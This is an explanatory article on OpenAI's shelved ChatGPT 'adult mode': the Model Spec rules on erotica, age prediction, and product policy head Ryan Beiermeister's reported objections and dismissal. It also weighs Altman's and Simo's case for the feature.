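# Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's adult mode

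## Background: the plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT

Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy team, reportedly told colleagues that she opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting that would have let adults have sexually explicit text conversations with the chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the plan in October 2025. OpenAI shelved the setting in March 2026 without releasing it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report.

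### The rules on sexual content before the announcement

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in the Model Spec, a public document it revises every few months. The edition in force when Altman made his announcement was dated 12 September 2025. The rule on erotica is almost the same in the editions before and after it, from April and 27 October. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention a change to the rule between those editions, so there is little doubt about what it was on the day of the announcement.

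In the October wording, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant not to generate erotica except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such material is appropriate. The ban applied to text, sound and pictures, and also covered extreme gore and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex.

Asking for a short story does not by itself create an "artistic" context, as OpenAI's worked example shows. In the example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model should decline the explicit part and write the scene with the sexual tension but without the graphic detail. An explicit version counts as a violation. In April, OpenAI (2025) also accepted a flat refusal of the same request, but by late October it had removed that option from the example. The removal fits OpenAI's move in September from plain refusals towards "safe completion", in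 which the model gives as much of an answer as the company considers safe.

OpenAI allowed plenty of sexual content. ChatGPT was supposed to give factual answers to factual questions about intercourse, and OpenAI counted a refusal as an error. ChatGPT could also translate, summarise or correct sexual text that the user pasted in, as long as it added nothing forbidden. OpenAI reasoned that this posed little added danger because the user already had the text.

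These rules were already looser than earlier ones. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, reported that OpenAI had relaxed the Spec's treatment of sexual and violent content in February 2025, as a move away from "AI paternalism", and that the new guidelines permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. Judging by the train story, the change did not go very far for an ordinary user. But in a comment beside the rule, OpenAI said that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings while keeping a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. That comment was already in the April edition, six months before Altman's post.

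OpenAI ranks the rules in the Spec by authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message (an instruction that the company adds to the conversation). OpenAI can use such a message to lift or change a system rule, but users and outside developers cannot. OpenAI gives the user's age as one reason for having the system level. It separated the two levels only in September 2025, citing the growing use of its models as agents and a wish for clarity, and did not mention erotica.

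The October edition of the Spec places the erotica rule at the system level, so OpenAI could lift the ban for a 40-year-old user and keep it for a 15-year-old without rewriting the rule for everyone. OpenAI lists the creation of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), content that sexually exploits children, among the harms that its models must never facilitate in any deployment. On paper, the company could therefore allow erotica and still prohibit CSAM. The Spec cannot establish whether a model that writes erotica will reliably refuse to produce CSAM, which has to be determined by observing how the model behaves.

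ChatGPT did not always follow the written rules, and OpenAI cautions that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT was producing graphic erotica for accounts registered as belonging to minors. The BBC's *ChatGPT will soon allow erotica for verified adults, says OpenAI boss* also mentions the episode. OpenAI said at the time that it was rolling out a fix.

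### What adult mode would have changed

Becher (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, described the plan more as a rollback of restrictions than as a new feature. An adult who asked for the train story could have received the explicit version. The filters for harmful material and for signs of distress would have stayed, along with the stricter limits for minors. Altman said in a separate post that users would not get erotica unless they asked for it (PinkNews, *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss*, 2025).

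ChatGPT would have generated erotic text but not erotic images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A company spokesperson characterised the result as smut rather than pornography. Altman's announcement had left this open, since "erotica" can mean pictures as well as prose. The BBC noted that Britain's Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornographic images, including AI-generated ones, but not for written erotica.

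### Altman's post of 14 October 2025

Altman announced the change on the social network X on Tuesday. The post, which NDTV's *ChatGPT To Turn More Human?* (2025) quoted at length, is mostly about mental health and personality. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful with mental health issues. He conceded that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools.

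Altman then promised that within a few weeks OpenAI would release a version of ChatGPT with more personality, which could answer in a very human-like way or act like a friend if the user wanted that. He promised that in December, "as we roll out age-gating more fully", it would allow still more, "like erotica for verified adults". He tied the December change to a principle of treating adult users like adults. Erotica was one example of this broader policy, and Altman later said that the point about erotica had "blown up" far more than he expected, Nolan reported.

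In August 2025, two months before Altman described OpenAI's caution, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. The BBC called it the first legal action to accuse OpenAI of wrongful death. The family's filing included chat logs in which Adam told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI told the BBC that it was reviewing the filing and extended its sympathies to the family. It announced tighter restrictions that same month. On 3 October, eleven days before Altman's post, it updated GPT-5 Instant, one of its main models, to detect emotional distress more accurately, calm such conversations and point people to crisis services. It had also begun to divert conversations that showed acute distress to models it considered better at handling them.

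These measures are probably among the "new tools" Altman meant, though he did not name any. He also gave no evidence in the post that the problems had eased. When a user replied that ChatGPT had turned into a "compliance bot", Altman answered that the very small percentage of users who are in mentally fragile states could have serious problems, and that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. He wrote that adults outside that group should have a great deal of freedom. The same arithmetic applies to sorting adults from teenagers, where even a small error rate could affect many people.

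Altman said that the new version would have more personality and behave more like what people had liked about "4o". He was referring to GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 and then restored after protests. Some of the protesters, Nolan wrote, complained of losing friendships and romantic relationships with the chatbot, and a petition to keep it drew almost six thousand signatures. OpenAI was therefore proposing to bring back a personality that some users had grown attached to, and to allow sexual conversation about two months later.

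The plan also seemed to conflict with what Altman had said in August. He told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud of how little OpenAI let itself be distracted by steps that would raise growth or revenue but conflict with its long-term goal. As an example, he said it had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, compared the two positions. They are not strictly contradictory, since a story written on request is a different product from an animated companion, but the contrast was easy for critics to see. Critics who attacked the plan within two days included the businessman Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group.

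On 27 October, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its written rules for its models, but kept the ban on erotica. The revision added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", meant to discourage the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Adult mode did not launch in December. By the middle of that month, Becher reported, the launch was forecast for early 2026.

### Who held which job

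Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, made that forecast. She was in charge of products such as ChatGPT and was second to Altman, the chief executive of the whole company. She left in July 2026, after a medical leave, and remained an adviser, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed adult mode before the company fired her in January 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Futurism and TechSpot. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister calls the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

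Her job seems to have carried less power over a launch than her title can suggest. In the job advertisement *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships*, OpenAI says its product policy team is responsible for developing, implementing, enforcing and communicating the policies that govern the use of its services. Usage policies set out what people may do with ChatGPT, whereas the Model Spec describes how the model should respond. Adult mode needed both, because OpenAI had said it would allow erotica only where its usage policies were met. The team's work would therefore have included the rules for what adults could ask for and the means of enforcing them.

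The advertisement does not list the decision to release a product among the team's responsibilities. On releases, it mentions only briefings and recommendations for senior leaders. It is undated, and OpenAI may have divided the work differently in Beiermeister's time. But the description suggests that she could shape the conditions for adult mode and argue against it, while executives above her decided whether to go ahead. Outside advisers had even less formal power. OpenAI's eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI also warned against the feature, Engadget reported, citing the Journal, but the company continued working on it.

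### How OpenAI tells adults from minors

To keep Altman's promise to "verified adults", OpenAI had to know which users were adults. Its age prediction software estimates from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18. According to Becher, these signals include word choice, topics and the hours when the person is active. OpenAI was still building the system when Altman made his post. It announced the rollout on 20 January in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) described the rollout as part of the preparation for adult content.

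Age verification checks a user's age against evidence such as a selfie or an identity document. An outside company, Persona, carries out the check. OpenAI says that it receives the user's date of birth or an age estimate but never the selfie or document, and that Persona deletes those within seven days.

OpenAI gives a more restricted version of ChatGPT, called the under-18 experience, to users who say they are minors or whom age prediction classifies as minors. Since December 2025 the company has had separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay. OpenAI also wants it to steer teenagers towards trusted people offline when a conversation becomes risky.

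Age-prediction software can mistake an adult for a minor or a minor for an adult. Misclassified adults can correct the error by verifying their age through Persona, but few misclassified minors would have a reason to report it.

The importance of this second error for adult mode depends on what "verified" meant, which Altman's post did not make clear. He may have meant that every adult who wanted erotica would have to show their face or a document. OpenAI's statement to Nolan a few days later suggests a looser requirement. If the company could not confirm a user's age with confidence, ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience, and adults could then prove their age to unlock adult capabilities. Under that reading, users the software confidently classified as adults might never have had to prove their age, and a minor misclassified this way would have had the same access to erotica as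 an adult.

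## What Beiermeister objected to, and how it is known

Beiermeister reportedly doubted that OpenAI could keep teenagers out of adult mode. The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources attributed this objection and three others to her in February 2026, about a month after OpenAI had fired her. No memo or public argument by her has surfaced, so outsiders know her views only from the Journal's report and the outlets that summarised it.

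### The four reported objections

The plainest of the four is that she opposed the launch. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that she told colleagues she was against OpenAI's plans. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) also describes an internal dispute, with pushback from some staff and members of OpenAI's Expert Council.

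Beiermeister and others at the company also worried about how the feature could affect certain users, according to The American Bazaar. "Certain users" is vague and could mean teenagers, people in mental distress, or people who come to rely on a chatbot for closeness. Landymore discusses unhealthy attachments to AI companions, and The American Bazaar mentions parasocial (one-sided) relationships with chatbots, but both articles present these as wider public concerns and do not attribute them to her. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the Expert Council unanimously opposed adult mode, but this doesn't show that she shared its members' reasons.

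Her other two objections were that OpenAI's measures against child-exploitation content were too weak and that the company could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers.

The outlets paraphrase these two objections differently. Landymore treats keeping adult content from teenagers as part of the exploitation problem, writing that Beiermeister found the guardrails too weak, "including when it came to walling off adult content from teens". Newser says she doubted both that exploitation content could be reliably blocked and that minors could be kept away from adult material. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax the restrictions'* also separates the two, and adds that she expected keeping teenagers out to be far harder than executives seemed to believe.

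The two concerns call for different remedies. Even with a perfect age check, a 40-year-old could ask for a sexual story about a child, so the model would also have to refuse such requests. Those refusals alone would not stop it from writing ordinary erotica for a 15-year-old.

### The safeguard objections as arguments

The Journal's sources described Beiermeister's conclusions more than her reasoning, so the two arguments below are reconstructions, and she may have argued differently. Each adds the premises that would lead someone with the reported worries to oppose the launch.

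The teenager objection, reconstructed:

1. Many teenagers use ChatGPT, and some of them would try to get erotica from it. (Factual.)
2. OpenAI's age checks would let a considerable number of these teenagers into adult mode. (Factual, though in late 2025 it was a forecast.)
3. OpenAI should not offer sexually explicit conversation to teenagers. (A judgment, which rests partly on facts about harm.)
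4. The benefit to adults does not justify letting in that many teenagers. (A judgment about acceptable risk.)
5. Therefore OpenAI should not launch adult mode with these age checks.

The reporting directly supports only the claim about the age checks. OpenAI accepted that teenagers should not have erotica, since it promised the feature only to verified adults. So Beiermeister and the executives must have disagreed about how many teenagers would get past the checks, or how many would be too many.

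TechRadar's paraphrase suggests that the disagreement was about how many minors the age check would miss. If so, measurement could help. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system classed roughly 12 percent of minors as adults, which gives some idea of the number. But two people can agree on the error rate and still disagree about the launch. No age check is perfect, so a company that tolerated no errors could hardly sell anything to adults only. Someone has to decide what rate is low enough, and the reports do not say what rate Beiermeister would have accepted.

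The exploitation objection, reconstructed:

1. OpenAI's safeguards sometimes fail to stop content that sexually exploits children. (Factual.)
2. They would fail more often under adult mode, because the model would have to tell permitted erotica from forbidden material instead of declining nearly all of it. (Factual, and also a forecast.)
3. OpenAI should not release a feature that adds to these failures unless it can hold them to a very low level. (A judgment about acceptable risk.)
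4. OpenAI could not yet hold them to that level. (Factual, once someone has set the level.)
5. Therefore OpenAI should not launch adult mode with these safeguards.

The sources attribute to Beiermeister the view that the measures weren't strong enough, which comes closest to the claim that OpenAI could not yet hold failures to an acceptable level. The claim that adult mode would make things worse goes beyond that, but the argument against adult mode needs it. Otherwise, weak safeguards are a reason to improve the safeguards whether or not OpenAI ever allows erotica. Landymore introduces the exploitation worry with "in addition", after describing Beiermeister's opposition to adult mode, and Newser does not explicitly tie the worry to the feature either. She could have been criticising OpenAI's protections in general. TechRadar treats the worry as a warning about adult mode, which is the more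 natural reading in context, but the paraphrases do not rule out the broader criticism.

"Child-exploitation content" is also ambiguous, since it could cover stories that ChatGPT writes, pictures that users upload, or both. OpenAI planned adult mode as text only, so the objection applies most directly to written material.

Twitter, now called X, faced a similar pair of objections in 2022, when it was considering letting people sell adult content to subscribers. Platformer's *How Twitter's child porn problem ruined its plans for an OnlyFans competitor* reports that a "Red Team", a group assigned to look for flaws in the plan, concluded that Twitter "cannot accurately detect child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity at scale". The company also lacked tools to verify that the people making and buying the material were adults.

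The accounts of Beiermeister's views do not explain how adult mode would make exploitation worse. Twitter's team did explain this for its own new feature. It found that the feature would worsen the existing problem because sellers would put more illegal material behind paywalls, where Twitter had few effective ways to find it. That explanation does not apply to ChatGPT, which has no paywalled sellers. The most plausible alternative is that a model that had declined almost all sexual content would now have to allow some and refuse the rest, and that line is difficult to draw.

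### Opposition in principle, or until the safeguards worked?

Both safeguard objections appear conditional, because saying that a barrier is too weak implies that a strong enough one would meet the complaint. Neither depends on believing that erotica is wrong or that adults shouldn't have it. If the reports had mentioned nothing else, the natural conclusion would be that Beiermeister opposed a launch in early 2026 with the protections OpenAI then had.

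The worry about certain users makes this less clear. If she meant adults who might come to harm, a better age check would not protect them, because they would pass it. OpenAI might have responded with other protections, such as limits on long conversations, or she might have thought no protection adequate. The reports also say she opposed the launch without mentioning any conditions under which she would have accepted it. That could reflect her position, or the conditions could have been lost when a source summarised her views and a reporter summarised the source.

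A conditional objection can also amount to a permanent one. If keeping teenagers out was much harder than executives believed, as TechRadar reports Beiermeister saying, the condition might have taken years to meet. Twitter's team objected that tools were missing, and the company delayed its project indefinitely in response.

In *Ryan Beiermeister OpenAI Case*, a post on a site for software developers, Maverick-jkp states that her concerns were about implementation and not the concept itself, and credits this to TechCrunch. But the post gets basic facts of the case wrong, including who accused whom, so it is not good evidence about her views. The conditional reading is still likelier, given what she reportedly complained about, but it is an inference that she has not confirmed.

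### How strong the evidence is

All four objections rest on anonymous sources. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* states this explicitly. The outlets do not say how many people described her opposition, whether those people heard it from her, or whether they had a stake in the dispute. Many outlets carried the story, but they were all repeating the Journal. In June 2026 the Journal wrote, without attributing the claim to sources, that Beiermeister lost her job after voicing opposition to the erotica plan. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished that article. The Journal evidently stood by its account, but its later article is not independent confirmation.

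Beiermeister and OpenAI both gave the Journal on-the-record statements, but neither statement establishes what she objected to. In the words outlets quoted, Beiermeister addressed only the discrimination allegation. OpenAI referred to "any issue she raised", which is consistent with her having raised issues, but did not specify any. Neither of them disputed in these statements that she had opposed adult mode, which mildly supports the report because both had a chance to correct it.

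The account also fits her job as head of OpenAI's product policy team, who would be expected to raise doubts about a feature like this one. The legal publication Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with Brian Fuller, who works on product policy at OpenAI, promised a conversation about how to question a product before its release, sometimes "loud enough to slow things down".

She very likely opposed the launch internally, and she probably questioned both safeguards. How she worded her doubts, how much weight she gave each, and what she proposed instead are much less certain.

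### The dismissal

OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence that the accounts do not explain. Gizmodo reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination and that OpenAI told her this was why it fired her. The accounts do not name the colleague or describe what she allegedly did. Only LatestLY mentions an internal investigation, so that detail is unconfirmed.

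"The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," Beiermeister told the Journal. OpenAI said she had "made valuable contributions" and that her departure was unrelated to "any issue she raised" at the company.

The two statements could both be true, because OpenAI could have fired Beiermeister in good faith over a false allegation. In the quoted statement, she denied the conduct but did not accuse OpenAI of punishing her for her views. Others have made that accusation. The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenAI so Desperate to Pump Erotica It Fired Staff Who Objected* argues that the leave, the complaint and the firing form "a sequence, not a coincidence". TechRadar calls the timing "difficult to ignore" but allows that the firing may have had nothing to do with her objections.

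The timing of Beiermeister's firing is weaker evidence than it seems that her objections led to it. OpenAI fired her about twelve weeks after Altman's post, so any objection she made in response to that announcement had to fall within those weeks, whatever the reason for her dismissal. Only TechRadar says the firing came "soon after" she raised her concerns, and none of the outlets dates them. She may also have objected earlier, because OpenAI had been writing publicly about a "grown-up mode" since at least April. A head of product policy routinely raises objections as part of the job, so almost any firing date would have fallen soon after one.

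Beiermeister's objections may still have played a part in her dismissal. OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying this, and its denial is only an assertion. There could also have been more than one cause. Her objections might have led executives to take a real complaint against her more seriously, or to try less hard to find reasons to keep her.

Landymore hints at another explanation. In early 2025 Beiermeister had started a mentorship programme in which women at OpenAI discussed their careers in small groups. Landymore mentions it alongside the discrimination charge and the Trump administration's pressure on companies over diversity programmes, and invites readers to "read between the lines". But the reports do not say that the male colleague's complaint concerned the programme, so the idea is speculation, though no more so than some of the claims about adult mode.

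The most useful evidence about why OpenAI fired Beiermeister would be the date of her colleague's complaint. If he made it before she objected to adult mode, retaliation would be harder to argue, though still possible. It would also help to know who decided to fire her, whether they knew of her objections, and what they wrote to one another at the time. An investigator's findings would help show whether the discrimination happened. Another useful comparison would be how OpenAI treated other employees who faced similar accusations or opposed adult mode. The accounts describe other internal critics but do not report that OpenAI dismissed any of them. That counts slightly against retaliation, though Beiermeister may have been more senior and more inconvenient than any of them.

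Much of this could come out in a lawsuit, where each side can demand documents from the other, but Beiermeister does not appear to have brought one. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued in a California court in June 2026 after losing his job. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) includes claims of retaliation under the state's whistleblower law. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* explains that raising concerns about a product can count as whistleblowing, particularly if the employee reasonably believes that the product is unsafe or breaks the law. An objection to adult mode on child-safety grounds might qualify. However, a possible claim does not prove retaliation, and people decline to sue for many reasons, including cost and private settlements.

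### Errors in circulation

Several mistakes have spread with the story, some of them important to how one judges it.

Landymore and TechRadar report that Beiermeister raised her objections to adult mode with colleagues, and no one has shown that she opposed it in public. But TechSpot wrote that she "had spoken out" against it, which suggests a public stand, and listed her case beside that of an engineer who publicly criticised his employer, the games company Ubisoft. The public learned of her opposition only after she had left.

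Beiermeister was the person accused in the discrimination complaint, according to the Journal's account as relayed by Gizmodo, TechSpot and The American Bazaar. The Maverick-jkp post wrongly says that she filed the complaint and that OpenAI fired her for it. The mistake may have come from headlines that mention a "discrimination claim" without identifying who made it. The post also says that OpenAI attributed the dismissal to her performance and "cultural fit", which doesn't match the company's statement to the Journal.

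OpenAI fired her in January. The Maverick-jkp post gives the date as February, which is when the Journal published its report. She had already left when OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction on 20 January, so her reported doubts about keeping teenagers out could not have been a reaction to how the system performed after its wide release.

The Ukrainian outlet Babel called the allegation sexual harassment, but the other accounts describe it as discrimination and none mentions sexual advances. The headline of Saha's *OpenAI Fires Policy Executive Ryan Beiermeister for Opposing ChatGPT Adult Mode* presents the disputed cause as fact, although the article reports OpenAI's explanation and Beiermeister's denial. Vendrell wrote in *Founders Fund Assembles Tech Titans To Play Mafia* that Altman had fired her. He may have approved the firing, but the other accounts do not say who made the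 decision.

### Her career before and after OpenAI

Before joining OpenAI, Beiermeister worked at two companies whose products had drawn heavy political scrutiny. She spent more than seven years at Palantir and then four on the product team at Meta, according to her LinkedIn profile, cited by The American Bazaar. At Palantir she became a vice president and led the development of Gotham, an analysis platform for military, intelligence and civil agencies, according to Founders Fund's *Ryan Beiermeister*. She has a degree in political science from Northwestern University, where she was a champion debater.

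Her work at Meta is her most relevant experience for judging adult mode. Slush's *Ryan Beiermeister*, a speaker's biography for a start-up conference in Helsinki, lists youth safety among the product areas she led at Meta, along with election integrity and public health. So she had probably dealt with teenagers getting around protections before she reportedly warned OpenAI about it. That experience makes her judgment worth taking seriously, but it does not show what she knew about ChatGPT's own error rates.

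In July 2026 she joined Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, as a partner. Kruppa reported in *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* that OpenAI is among the firm's biggest investments in artificial intelligence. Working for an investor in the company that fired her gives her a professional reason not to criticise it in public. Her silence is therefore poor evidence that she has changed her mind or that the Journal's sources misrepresented her.

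She and Altman have appeared together since the dismissal, in a filmed series that Founders Fund launched in June 2026. In it, technology executives play Mafia, a party game about finding the secret killers in a group. Altman joked that if he got killed, he would be "heavily suspicious of Ryan B". Beiermeister said the same about him, and the other players soon eliminated Altman. The Journal's article about the series does not quote her on adult mode, and no later interview or post in which she discusses it has been found.

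## The case for adult mode made by Sam Altman and Fidji Simo

Altman defended adult mode mainly in two posts on X, on 14 and 15 October 2025. Simo later forecast a launch in the first quarter of 2026, and in February 2026 she made a separate argument about attachment to chatbots. Both spoke publicly, and the reports do not describe what either told Beiermeister inside the company.

### Who pushed for it

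Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* names Altman as the feature's backer, and he seems to have announced it largely on his own initiative. He gave employees no warning, according to The Decoder's report on the Journal's account, and posted only hours after OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council. Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that the promise blindsided executives, among others. In the week of the announcement, Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cited multiple people who said the remark was unplanned and surprised the company's press team. Semafor published five months before the Journal, so the two accounts are probably independent.

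The public promise and the December date probably surprised the staff more than the idea did. OpenAI had been writing about a "grown-up mode" since April. In an earlier statement on teenagers, freedom and privacy, OpenAI also said it used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" internally.

Simo's part is harder to establish. Some outlets say she oversaw adult mode, which is true in the sense that she oversaw nearly everything OpenAI sold. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* that the company hired her to run a new division with all its products and business operations. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* that by February 2026 Altman supervised research and computing, while Simo oversaw ChatGPT, the video app Sora, the coding tool Codex, the enterprise business and advertising. She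 probably oversaw Beiermeister's team too, though Heath does not list it.

Simo publicly forecast the launch and defended the feature in an interview. The claim that she proposed adult mode, championed it internally, or overruled Beiermeister is an inference from her job. The idea is older than her tenure, which began in August 2025. The American Bazaar describes her only as the executive who oversaw consumer products and gave reporters the date.

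### Altman's argument

Altman's case for allowing erotica on request started from the principle that OpenAI should treat adults as adults. OpenAI had already given examples of this principle. ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but should do so if an adult asked. It would not explain how to commit suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. The company wanted to extend freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom".

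After critics attacked the plan, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He added that AI was becoming more important in people's lives, so letting them use it as they wanted was an important part of OpenAI's mission, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

To explain how OpenAI would handle children, Altman pointed to R-rated films, which society restricts by age but does not ban. He said OpenAI would continue to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Even for adults, he said in a passage that Futurism quoted, OpenAI would still not allow things that harm other people, and it would treat users in a mental-health crisis "very different from users who are not".

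His remaining premise was the factual one that OpenAI had reduced ChatGPT's mental-health risks enough to relax the rules in most cases.

If Altman and Simo are right about all of this, OpenAI has little reason left to refuse an adult who asks for a sex scene. But much of their case depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which can't be determined from Altman's principle of adult freedom.

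The film comparison supports Altman's case on who should have access better than his case on the content itself. A film is the same for every viewer, ends after two hours, and is watched by someone before it is rated. ChatGPT would have written new material for each user, for as long as the user liked, and nobody would have read it first. A cinema ticket seller can also look at the customer, whereas OpenAI planned to rely at least partly on age prediction.

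The mental-health premise was the weakest part of the case. Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*, cites figures published that October which estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent every week. Those figures do not refute Altman, who may have meant that ChatGPT had become better at responding to such users, which could be true even if their number stayed the same. But any improvements OpenAI had made by October were in a chatbot that was supposed to decline erotica, so it could not infer from its existing results how vulnerable users would fare with one that wrote it.

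Altman's "moral police" line also answered some critics much better than others. According to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation held that nobody, adults included, should have erotic roleplay with a chatbot. Altman's reply directly addresses that view about what adults may do. Mark Cuban, by contrast, wrote, "I don't see how OpenAI can age gate successfully enough," and added that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be for young adults. Beiermeister's reported doubts about keeping teenagers out resemble Cuban's. A person can agree with Altman that adults should choose their own reading and still think the age check lets too many children through.

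### Simo's forecasts and her view of attachment

Simo had spent a decade at Facebook, now Meta, and ran the Facebook app for the last two and a half years. In an interview that Wired published on 17 November 2025, she said that Meta had not done well at "actually anticipating the risks that our products would create in society". Paoli, who reported the interview, wrote that mental health was one of Simo's first initiatives at OpenAI and that she had overseen new parental controls. Simo said that new behaviours emerged every week with the features OpenAI launched, and that each could be another safety problem. She said that with 800 million people using ChatGPT weekly, doing the right thing every time was "exceptionally hard", so the company tried to catch as much as it could and kept refining its models.

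She described a steady supply of new problems, whereas Altman's post a month earlier had suggested that OpenAI had the serious ones under control. The two accounts can be reconciled, since he was discussing known risks and she was discussing those that new features bring. Her remark is more relevant here because adult mode was itself a new feature. Catching what one can and then refining also works better for some errors than for others, since OpenAI can later correct a clumsy answer but cannot undo a sexual conversation that a child has already had.

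On 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Simo told reporters that she expected adult mode to launch in the first quarter of 2026 (Gizmodo, *ChatGPT's 'Adult Mode' Is Coming in 2026*; Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*). According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI wanted to get better at age prediction first and was testing in selected countries whether the software could identify teenagers without misidentifying adults. Simo also linked the launch to the age checks in an interview the same day, which TBPN Digest (2025) summarised.

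Simo gave a release date but also accepted that the age check had to improve first. It is unclear from the accounts which would take priority if they conflicted. Beiermeister's reported position on the age check was similar, but she and Simo seem to have differed over how hard it would be to improve. Simo's timetable allowed about three and a half months, while TechRadar reported that Beiermeister thought executives were underestimating the task. OpenAI missed the date, which supports Beiermeister's view, although age prediction was not the only cause of the delay.

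Simo gave her fuller defence on the podcast Access, which released the interview on 11 February 2026. Heath, one of the hosts, wrote that they had recorded it the previous Friday, about a month after OpenAI fired Beiermeister. MediaPost's *Simo* reports three points from it. Simo said sexual content would be for people aged 18 or over and would appear only if they asked for it, so nobody would run into it while booking a trip. She said emotional relationships with chatbots would become an "accepted thing", because people "are built to develop attachment to intelligent things". She also said OpenAI was studying how to prevent "the bad kind of attachments", with help from a network of psychologists.

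The promise to provide erotica only on request protects people who do not want it, which has some value in a product many people use for work. It does not protect the users Beiermeister was reportedly worried about, because a curious 15-year-old would ask for erotica, and an adult who had come to depend on the chatbot for closeness very likely would too.

Simo had fairly good grounds for saying that attachment comes naturally. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) that same week found it unsurprising because people form strong feelings for cars and houses. Jones (2026) found in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* that some users already treat relationships with chatbots as ordinary. One of them, a 45-year-old mother who considers herself married to a ChatGPT companion, said that her family had come to accept it after several months. She was also working with a therapist to cut her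 time with the chatbot from fifteen hours a day to eight. Her case fits Simo's prediction, but it also shows that acceptance is a poor test of safety, as did the decades in which people accepted smoking in offices.

Simo distinguished good attachments from bad ones, so she needed a way to tell them apart. By her own account, OpenAI was still studying how to do this when the launch was supposed to be weeks away. The Expert Council had unanimously opposed adult mode the month before. MediaPost does not say whether the network of psychologists included any council members, and a company can consult psychologists without following their advice.

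Simo's record on adult mode is mixed by the standard she set in November. She was looking for risks before the launch, which she said Meta had failed to do, but OpenAI had announced the feature and set two successive launch dates before that work was finished.

### The commercial motive

Altman and Simo did not publicly present adult mode as a way to make money, but the Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that Altman suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. He had made a similar point in an interview with Cleo Abram in August 2025, two months before he announced adult mode. When he mentioned not having added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, Abram remarked that one would probably get people to spend more time in it. He answered, "Apparently, it does" (404 Media published the exchange).

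OpenAI had reasons to want adult mode. Altman made his October announcement amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). In December the company declared an internal "Code Red" to speed up ChatGPT's growth as it competed with Google and Anthropic. Simo was under pressure to make the products profitable, according to a Business Insider profile quoted in Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI's 'CEO of Applications'* (2026).

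The demand was real, though the figures for it vary with what people count:

- About 29 million people actively used chatbots made for romantic or sexual bonding in October 2025, according to research by Zilan Qian of Oxford University's China Policy Lab. O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, notes that this leaves out people who use general chatbots in the same way.
- About one in five American adults had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, in a finding from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute that Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported.
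- Nearly one in three of 1,012 American adults told a counselling company, Vantage Point, that they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

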